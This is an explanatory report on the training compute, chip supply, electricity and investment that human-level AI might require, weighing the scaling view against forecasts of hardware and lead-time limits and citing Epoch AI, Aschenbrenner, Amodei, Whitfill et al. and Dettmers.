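# The compute and chips needed to reach human-level AI, and whether current approaches can get there

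## What is being asked, and how computation is measured

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which contain a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, developers run data through it, measure how wrong its output is, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat. They call the arithmetic this takes "compute", and for more than a decade they have built better systems largely by using more of it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, attributes a significant portion of recent gains in AI performance to this growth. This report asks how much compute human-level AI would take, whether the world can supply the chips, electricity and money for it, and, if it can, whether present methods would get there.

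Human-level AI here means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that skilled people do. Forecasters often mean something else by it, and the difference matters. This section starts with units, because they cause much of the confusion in this debate.

### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one multiplication or addition of two numbers, as the host explains in AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), a podcast interview with Epoch's director. Researchers measure the total work in a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). They also estimate the brain's speed in FLOP/s. They write large totals in shorthand: 4e25 is a 4 followed by 25 zeros, and each increase of one in the number after the "e" makes the total ten times as large, or one "order of magnitude" larger.

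Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction, which some authors count as one operation and others as two. Epoch counts two, as chip makers do in their data sheets. Older papers often measure computation in petaflop/s-days, a unit that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) defines as 8.64e19 FLOP.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to make a model. Inference compute is the FLOP used to run the model each time someone queries it.

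Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that, by Epoch AI's figures, performs about 1e15 FLOP/s when it stores each number in 16 binary digits (bits) and about 2e15 when it uses 8, which is less precise. Epoch uses the 8-bit speed in its own tallies, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* sets one H100-equivalent at 1,979 trillion operations per second. Counting by 16-bit speed gives the same result only for chips whose speed also doubles at 8 bits. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page puts the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026, although it contains far fewer actual chips, which are newer Nvidia models.

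### One training run, worked both ways

Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example because Meta published the details of its training run when it released the model in July 2024. Most leading developers keep these details secret. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. A token is a fragment of text, in Llama's case about four characters of English.

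The standard rule is that training compute equals 6 × parameters × tokens. Here that gives:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

which is the figure Meta reports.

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. In the forward pass, which turns the input into a prediction, the network multiplies a value by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the correction can reach earlier layers. Each calculation takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP.

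The rule is an approximation that ignores the computation a model uses to compare each token with the others in its context, the stretch of text it can consult at once. Kaplan and colleagues give a formula for this extra computation. For Llama, it adds about 4% at the 8,000-token context used for most of the training, but about two thirds at the full 128,000 tokens. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which route each token through only part of the network, analysts count only the parameters active for each token, as *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does in its estimates.

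The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they achieve, and by the time. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s, and Epoch AI gives the duration as 72 days, or about 6.2 million seconds:

16,000 × 1e15 FLOP/s × 40% × 6.2 million seconds ≈ 4e25 FLOP

The 40% is the utilisation, the share of the chips' rated speed achieved in practice. Chips fall short of their rated speed because they have to wait for data from memory and from other chips, and because the work never divides perfectly among thousands of processors. Meta reports 38–43%, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* page gives 30–50% as typical for a large run. Hardware failures also interrupt runs, and Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty processors.

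The two answers agree, but this is a weaker check than it looks because the hardware method depends on the operation count. Engineers calculate utilisation by dividing the operations the model requires, counted much as above, by the operations the chips could have done in the same time. The agreement does confirm that the number of chips and the 72 days are consistent with a model of this size.

The same reasoning gives the compute needed to run the model. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or about 8e11 FLOP for each token Llama reads or writes. Processing about 47 trillion tokens would therefore take as much compute as training did. This matters for human-level AI because there might be enough compute to train such a system but not enough to run many copies of it.

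### The record of training compute so far

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3.1e23 FLOP to train, according to a table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The later figures below are mostly Epoch AI's estimates, and some are based on little evidence.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1e23 | Parameter and token counts | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* |
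| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | Hardware and duration, from secondhand reports | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8e25 | Developer's own figure | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5e26 | Speculative, by comparison with other models | Epoch AI |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6e26 | Training time, hardware and company statements | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5e26 | Estimate | Epoch AI |

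Epoch AI's database grades its compute estimates by confidence and gives each grade a 90% range, which is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". When a company discloses almost nothing, Epoch sometimes estimates a model's compute from its test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

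Parameter counts, which news reports tend to quote, are a poor measure of training compute. Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, yet *ÜberWeb* estimates that it took about five times as much compute, because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown steadily since 2020, at roughly 5x a year according to Epoch AI, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x. Growth between the first and last models in the table, GPT-3 and Grok 4, was slightly slower, at about 1,600-fold in five years, or a little over 4x a year. Some of the growth came from longer training runs, whose length has increased by about 1.4x a year. That cannot go on for long, since Epoch estimates that a run of more than about nine months is a poor use of resources.

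No public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026 had turned up by October of that year. Epoch's summary of late September still names Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page showed no newer record in late November. Companies have published less, so the lack of a newer record doesn't show that growth has stopped. SpaceX's stock-market filing of May 2026, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, states that Grok 5 was then in training at Colossus 2, but the quoted passage has no FLOP figure. If the whole site ran for 72 days, as in Llama's training, and at the same utilisation, it could perform about 2.8e27 FLOP, between five and six times the Grok 4 figure. This gives a sense of what is physically possible but is not an estimate for Grok 5, partly because Anthropic and Cursor use the same data centre.

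These totals also leave out later fine-tuning, which Epoch records separately from the main run, so a model's figure depends partly on where its developer draws the line between the two. They exclude the trial runs that came before the model, too. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that labs use a great deal of compute on those runs.

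The same article shows why raw FLOP can mislead. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked improvements in method that its rivals had. Analysts try to capture such improvements with "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system would take 1e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If today's algorithms need only a hundredth of that compute, the physical requirement is 1e28 FLOP. Comparing the 1e30 figure directly with Grok 4's 5e26 would overstate the gap by a factor of 100.

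### What would count as getting there

The literature repeatedly uses four targets: human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI and full automation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky instead proposed "transformative AI", which would bring about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Full automation is stricter because it requires machines to be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

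An AI system could meet one of these definitions and not another. One that could only do scientific research might transform the economy and still be bad at most jobs. "Most economically valuable work" allows large gaps in what a system can do, whereas full automation includes plumbing and nursing, and so requires robots as well as trained models. Some of the difference is only wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and separately when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These dates are hard to reconcile, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The answers date from 2023 and AI has advanced a lot since, but the 69-year gap shows how much a forecast can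 depend on the question.

If training compute keeps growing 5x a year, a target that needs ten times as much compute as another would arrive about 17 months later, and one that needs a thousand times as much would arrive a little over four years later. An estimate of the compute required is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which target it was made for.

### Three readings of "can current approaches get there?"

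People who argue about whether current approaches will suffice are often answering different questions.

The narrowest version of the question is whether more pretraining alone would be enough to reach human-level AI. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. In this version, developers keep the same method and only increase its scale. Grok 4's reception is weak evidence that this would not be enough, since it is a single model and its methods may have lagged.

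A broader question is whether everything developers now do, taken together, can reach human-level AI. They pretrain a model, then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well. They also let it reason at length before it answers, give it tools, and keep refining every step. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that progress comes increasingly from techniques like these, applied after pretraining, although extra compute for pretraining also continues to help. A person can therefore doubt that pretraining is enough and still expect the combination to succeed. The methods also change quickly, so a claim about "current approaches" from 2024 may be out of date. That year, Meta chose a simple method for Llama's later training because it considered more complex reinforcement-learning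 algorithms less stable and harder to scale.

The broadest question is whether any deep-learning system, meaning any large neural network that learns from data, could reach human level, even with a design nobody has invented yet. A "yes" would be of little help in predicting the next few years, and the compute such a design would need could be far above or below today's trend.

Present trends are most informative about the middle question, which also matters most for plans to build data centres now. There are three competing views on it, and the last two can both be true.

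- **Scaling will be enough.** More compute, together with the steady improvements that developers already make, will carry present methods to human-level AI.
- **The inputs will run short first.** Chips, electricity or money will stop growing fast enough before training and inference reach the scale required.
- **Current methods fall short at any affordable scale.** Present systems lack something that human-level work requires, and no amount of compute that anyone could pay for will supply it.

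## The view that scaling current methods will be enough

The case for scaling began with the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a founder of modern reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of research that general methods that exploit more computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He describes the same pattern in several fields. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress stalls, and the breakthrough comes from a simpler method that uses far more computing power. Chess programmers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. The pattern repeated in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves.

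In his two-page essay, Sutton doesn't estimate how much computation human-level AI would take or single out language models, about which he has since expressed doubts. The history may also be less one-sided than he suggests. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), points out that brute-force search fails on almost every problem of realistic size, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently.

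Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the argument about language models a year later, just after OpenAI announced GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he admits he had thought further scaling might be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and its error continued the downward curve seen in much smaller models. It could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to.

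In Branwen's explanation, a small network with little training predicts text containing sums roughly by memorising worked examples. The internet contains too many sums to store, so with enough data the simplest way to predict them all is a procedure for arithmetic, and training pushes a large network towards it. He generalises this into the "scaling hypothesis", that intelligence is just simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at enormous scale. With heavy irony, he suggested that 100 times GPT-3's scale might bring human-like performance in many domains, for at most a hundredth of the cost of the Manhattan Project. Developers have since passed that scale, first narrowly with models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 120 times GPT-3's training compute, and then by a wide margin. Whether the forecast came true depends on how broadly "many domains" is read.

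Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he reached this view earlier. He has repeated a remark that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made in about 2015: "The models, they just want to learn." Leopold Aschenbrenner uses it as the epigraph to *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). In 2017 Amodei wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". According to *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (Patel, 2026), he argued in it that a few things matter most: raw compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, an objective that scales, and numerical stability.

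Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still held the same hypothesis. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that pretraining had well-known public trends, but nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning. According to Patel, Amodei answered that gains from reinforcement learning follow the same pattern. If most of the evidence for that is inside the companies, outsiders have to take much of the claim on trust.

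### The argument as four premises

One of the clearer outlines of the argument comes from a sceptic. *Larger language models may disappoint you*, a post from the GPT-3 era, sets out "the enthusiast's argument", which it credits to Branwen among others, as a numbered list. In its present form the argument needs four premises:

1. Capability rises predictably with effective compute.
2. Human level lies within an amount of effective compute that developers can reach.
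3. Developers can buy the inputs in time.
4. The gaps that remain will yield to further training.

Predictable returns from scaling matter most to the arguments of Sutton, who infers them from history, and Amodei, who extends them from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Scaling laws predict a model's error in predicting text, but the premise also requires that lower error lead to useful ability. Branwen concedes that the curves don't show what abilities each further reduction in error will bring. The sceptical post predicted little benefit, with larger models producing text that sounded more like reasoning but not becoming smart in any way that GPT-3 was not.

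Aschenbrenner's argument depends most on the premise that human level is within reach, which he supports mainly by analogy with past jumps in capability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tries to estimate how much each tenfold increase in effective compute improves performance. On exams where the spread of human scores is known, GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute, which suggests a gain of roughly one standard deviation per tenfold increase. At that rate, five such increases would lift an average performer to about one in 3.5 million. That figure is hard to take literally because it extrapolates a comparison of exam scores far beyond the data, and Redwood itself says its estimate has "big error bars". Ajeya Cotra has approached the same question through comparisons with the brain and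 evolution.

Genewein and colleagues think that billions of fast copies of a human-level system would together clearly amount to more than human-level intelligence. They therefore think the most important question is whether the inputs to scaling can keep growing for long enough.

Branwen relies most on the last premise, that the remaining gaps will close. His central observation is that the flaws of small networks disappear in large ones. Amodei relies on this premise too. Patel pointed out to him that employees learn on the job over months, while models don't. According to *Dario Amodei — We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, a written summary of the interview, Amodei replied that broad pretraining, plus the ability to consult a million tokens of context, already covers most of what people mean by this. This premise is the hardest of the four to test in advance, because it concerns abilities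 that nobody has yet produced.

### Aschenbrenner's count

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It remains the most detailed numerical version of the argument. He measures progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute, estimating how many separated GPT-2 from GPT-4 and how many more would follow.

| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
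|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 | 2, possibly close to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess 5 |

Aschenbrenner takes his figures for past compute from Epoch AI, whose estimates imply that GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2. For algorithms, he relies on studies which found that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude. He estimates that physical compute also grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the combined gain is about tenfold a year.

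That makes four in four years, but his best guess is five. The numbers fit better if the count starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, because that leaves more than five years until the end of 2027.

He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and infers that another jump of the same size would reach the level of PhDs and experts. He admits that such comparisons are "difficult and flawed", but much of his argument depends on this one. He writes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". He defines AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is a narrower target than nearly all skilled cognitive work. He expects automated researchers to solve the remaining problems.

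He separately counts gains from "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem step by step, using tools, or consulting more context. Aschenbrenner cites an Epoch survey that found such techniques typically improve results on many benchmarks as much as 5 to 30 times more compute would. He thought the largest remaining gain would come from longer reasoning. Models in 2024 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, which he equates with a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens would correspond to months. In experiments on the board game Hex, using about 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play made up for using one order of magnitude less in training. At that rate, four orders of magnitude more compute for reasoning would be worth about three in pretraining, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Three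 months after he wrote this, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length.

He cites MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, as evidence that gaps in models' abilities close. When researchers released it in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems, and the original paper argued that larger models alone would not be a practical solution. The best score was 50% a year later and over 90% by 2024. The example supports his case less clearly than he suggests, because the paper had also said that new algorithms would probably be needed. The model that reached 50% answered each question 64 times and took the majority vote, and later gains drew on step-by-step reasoning. MATH is therefore better evidence for scale combined with steady improvements in method than for scale alone.

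He saw a shortage of data as the main threat. Llama 3 had already trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, the standard archive of web text, contains only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He expected developers to overcome the shortage with synthetic data and models that learn from their own attempts, but he saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

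### The trillion-dollar cluster

In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner works out what the same trend in physical compute would require of industry.

| Year | Largest training cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
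| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

He starts with the cost of about 25,000 A100s, the chip before the H100, at $1 an hour each for two to three years. A cluster 10,000 times as powerful would cost $5 trillion at the same prices. He reduces this to about $1 trillion by assuming that a dollar buys 35% more computation every year. Compounded over all eight years, that rate would bring the cost closer to half a trillion dollars, though he calls these rough numbers and expects new power plants to add to the bill.

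He assumes each H100-equivalent needs one kilowatt of power. A 100 GW cluster running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of US generation. He proposes using natural gas, and estimates that about 1,200 new wells in the Marcellus shale, around Pennsylvania, could supply enough of it and that the power plants would cost about $100 billion.

He estimated that a full year's output from the most advanced production lines of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, could supply the cluster's chips. He expected tighter limits in the near term on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and on advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the processor. Because other AI work would need chips too, TSMC would have to build dozens of new factories at around $20 billion each. With memory and packaging included, the total cost could exceed $1 trillion.

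Aschenbrenner thinks a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less, will probably be enough for AGI. He thinks a trillion-dollar cluster would be used for superintelligence, or for AGI if it proves harder than he expects.

### How the projections have fared

The hardware has arrived roughly on schedule. He projected a cluster of about a million H100-equivalents for 2026, and Colossus 2 had reached that size by August, though nobody has shown that a single training run used all of it. If training compute had grown at his projected rate since GPT-4's release, frontier models would have used about 3e26 FLOP in mid-2025. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used more than that and Claude Opus 4 about half as much.

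AI spending has grown faster than he expected. He forecast worldwide AI investment of about $150 billion in 2024 and $500 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put those four companies' capital spending at $410 billion in 2025, although not all of it goes on AI. Revenue has grown a little more slowly than he expected. If OpenAI's revenue had kept doubling every six months, it would have reached an annual rate of nearly $13 billion by June 2025, but the company reported $10 billion.

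Aschenbrenner was right that electricity would become the binding constraint, but he was too optimistic in thinking that developers could solve this by building gas plants in about two years. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his forecasts, reports that waiting times for large gas turbines reached six years and that manufacturers had sold their output through 2027.

His one precise forecast about ability also proved correct. He expected models to master GPQA within a generation or two. GPQA is a test of PhD-level science questions on which the best model then scored about 60% and specialists about 80%. The same review gives scores of 88% for GPT-5 and 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All this is decent evidence that companies can buy the inputs, but much weaker evidence about whether human level lies five orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4, because exam questions leave out most of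 what a researcher does.

### What the developers say in 2026

Amodei has given the shortest forecast. Patel reports that in February Amodei predicted "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years and was nearly certain of it by 2035. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Such a researcher is close to Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI, and the target is slightly later than his date.

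Genewein and colleagues are more guarded. Their main subject is the road from AGI to superintelligence, and scaling is one of four routes they consider, alongside new paradigms, large groups of cooperating systems, and AI that improves itself. They estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three annual rates:

1.5 (hardware per dollar) × 2.5 (investment) × 3 (algorithms) ≈ 11

They round this down to a factor of 10 per year, which would mean a thousandfold increase in three years. Aschenbrenner gives the same rate, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since they cite him for the concept and both rely on Epoch's data.

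They are less sure what a thousandfold increase in compute would achieve. If each new step in ability requires many times more compute than the last, exponential growth in compute brings only steady progress.

The paper also lists seven possible frictions. Data may run out, or the demand for money, chips and energy may grow too fast to meet. Neural networks may prove insufficient. Research may get harder once the easy discoveries have been made. Models that learn from human concepts may be unable to form their own, and developers may lack a way to score a model's general ability once it exceeds that of the human scorers. Governments or companies may also slow things down deliberately. The paper pairs each friction with something that could offset it, such as simulated data for a data shortage, and leaves open which frictions will matter.

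Genewein and colleagues disagree with Amodei about what reaching AGI requires. They report a fairly broad consensus that current methods are insufficient, even with long reasoning and tools. Models still need to learn continually, handle nearly unlimited context and make sound decisions in interactive settings. They class these advances as "evolutions" of the current paradigm, and large research communities are already pursuing them. Genewein and colleagues' position is compatible with the view that current methods will reach AGI if developers keep refining them, but not with the view that the methods of 2026 need only more compute.

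Several people who hold the scaling view have a financial interest in it. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells the AI systems being scaled, as do OpenAI and Google. Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that Aschenbrenner is an AI investor. Companies' spending is a better guide to their beliefs than their announcements. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei's interview covered whether Anthropic is buying too little compute for its own forecasts.

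Some people outside the industry also hold this view. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its scenario *AI 2027* on similar trends. *The case for AGI by 2030* concludes, more conditionally, that investment and the research workforce will probably start to hit bottlenecks around 2030, so either AGI arrives by about then or progress slows markedly. Aschenbrenner agrees, under the heading "this decade or bust". He argues that a trillion-dollar cluster is close to the most that anyone could pay for, that chips can be specialised for AI only once, and that most of the available talent will soon be working on the problem. He expects more than ten orders of magnitude of effective compute this decade and a "slow slog" after the early 2030s.

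## The view that chips, power or money will run short first

Some people accept that scaling works but doubt that developers can keep it up for long enough. AI companies have increased their compute quickly by spending more each year and taking a growing share of the chips that existing factories make. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Toby Ord of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative argues that neither source of growth can last indefinitely. Once both run out, compute can grow only as fast as companies build new factories and power plants.

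A made-up example shows how sharp the change could be. Suppose AI companies buy a tenth of all advanced chips, and factories raise their output by 20% a year. By outbidding other customers, the AI companies can double their purchases every year for about four and a half years. After that, they are buying every chip, so their purchases can grow by only 20% a year.

### Longer lead times

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that growth will slow well before that point. Lead time here means the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it.

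The essay first considers whether investors would pay for a thousandfold increase in compute. Nobody knows what it would earn, and it would cost at least a thousand times as much. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre alone needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. Investors are therefore likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, then see what the resulting products earn before deciding whether to pay for the next. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

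Each increase also takes longer than the last, because larger projects require slower kinds of construction. Each dollar figure below is the developer's total investment in compute when that constraint starts to matter.

| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
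| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Some of these estimates are optimistic about how fast companies can build. Meta expects to finish Hyperion, a data centre of more than 1.5 GW, four to five years after starting, but Epoch uses a shorter figure because companies build large sites in phases and can use the first buildings before the rest are finished. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years because the machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive. The factory then has to install them and learn to make chips with few defects.

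Epoch concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors wait for the results of one step before they pay for the next, so longer steps mean slower growth. In 2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, which is also Aschenbrenner's date. Epoch expects growth to slow and puts the date around 2035.

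A rough reconstruction gives the same date. If each tenfold increase adds a year to the lead time, a 2.2-fold increase adds about four months, because it is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. The first 2.2-fold increase then takes 16 months instead of 12, the second takes 20, and after a little over five increases the delays total about five years. The result is sensitive to the assumed lead time, and the essay isn't quite consistent about it. It gives a year per tenfold increase in one place, implies eight months in another, and acknowledges that the true figure could be four. With four months, the same arithmetic delays the cluster by less than two years.

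The slowdown applies to a company's total compute. Epoch thought training runs could still grow 5x a year for another one or two years, because companies could move chips from other work to training.

Companies may also find ways to shorten lead times. xAI, for example, built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Developers can apply for permits before they have the funding, and a government that treated AI as a wartime project could pay to speed up the work. Epoch doubts such measures would be enough to prevent a slowdown.

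Epoch's assumption that investors will wait looks weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, the four largest technology companies planned 77% more capital spending in 2026 than in 2025, before anyone could know what the previous year's data centres would earn. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, forecast in October 2026 that data centres would add 50 GW in 2027. It considers 2028 "less secure", mainly because of a long freeze on permits in Texas, which is the kind of construction delay Epoch describes.

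### How much a slowdown would delay progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI's abilities. It measures ability by "time horizon", a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. For software tasks at 50% success, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

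Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, where C is training compute and A is the gain from algorithms. The second describes how algorithms improve. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once growth is steady, algorithms improve λ/β times as fast as experimental compute grows.

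Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Given the model, this implies that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

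Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They also cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Together these figures imply that a tenfold increase in both training and experimental compute would make the time horizon nearly eight times as long, because the experiments would also produce better algorithms.

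They checked part of the model on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share methods but differ in compute. A single slope fitted both families well, explaining about 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. They don't consider the test decisive, and the gains did level off somewhat in the largest models.

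The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029, as on the old trend. At 80% success, the one-month horizon is delayed by seven years. If returns to compute diminish, as they may have for the largest Llama and Qwen models, the delay for even a one-week horizon at 50% success grows from two years to seven.

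Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose human-level AI needs 100 times as much compute as developers have when growth slows. Getting there would have taken just under three years at 5x a year, but would take more than eleven at 1.5x. This is why some people who think AGI could come soon also think that, if it doesn't, it may come much later. Aschenbrenner's "this decade or bust" is one version of this view. Ord adds that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, the reason may be that such AI needs new concepts, and nobody can predict when those will come. He also points out that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to AGI, so we don't know how close a one-month horizon would be to it.

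The model's most debatable assumption is that compute for experiments, rather than researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. As the paper states plainly, this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. An appendix adds human researchers to the model, and halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version assumes OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year, which is far slower than research labour would grow if a huge number of capable AI researchers suddenly became available.

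### The limits of the chips themselves

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that the amount of computation a dollar buys will keep rising at its 2018–2025 rate. Tim Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that it won't. He works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and is known for methods that store a model's numbers in fewer bits.

His argument begins with the resources needed to move data from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but they help less with moving data, and he says the resources needed for that rise with the square of the distance. Memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. A manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but they would sit idle until data reached them.

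Dettmers thinks performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features designers can add only once. These include high-bandwidth memory, circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, and the move to 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. He thinks the easy savings end at 4 bits, and that any further change trades memory against speed. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack might help until 2026 or 2027.

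Without disputing scaling laws, he argues that steady improvement in AI has always required exponentially more computation, which was affordable because chips kept getting better. Without better chips, the cost rises exponentially too. In December 2025, he predicted that scaling had one or two more years left.

Other evidence only partly supports him. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that transistor density at the best available price stopped improving more than a decade ago, although density in the most advanced chips was still growing exponentially. His title also claims more than the hardware argument supports. He counts physical work as part of AGI, and part of his case is that training data for robots costs too much to collect, which has little bearing on AI that does only cognitive work.

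Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level programs for AI chips at the cloud company Together AI, replied that developers waste much of the hardware they already have. According to *Research POV* (2025), Together AI's summary of his essay, leading training runs often reach only about 20% of their chips' rated speed, and inference often reaches less than 10%. Fu also calls current models a "lagging indicator", because developers trained them on older chips and had not yet used the newest clusters of 100,000 or more chips.

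These gains are limited. Raising utilisation from 20% to 40%, roughly the level Meta reached with Llama 3.1, would double the useful compute. Training compute is growing 5x a year, so it doubles about every five months anyway. Inference has more room to improve, though its low utilisation is partly due to the slow data movement that Dettmers describes.

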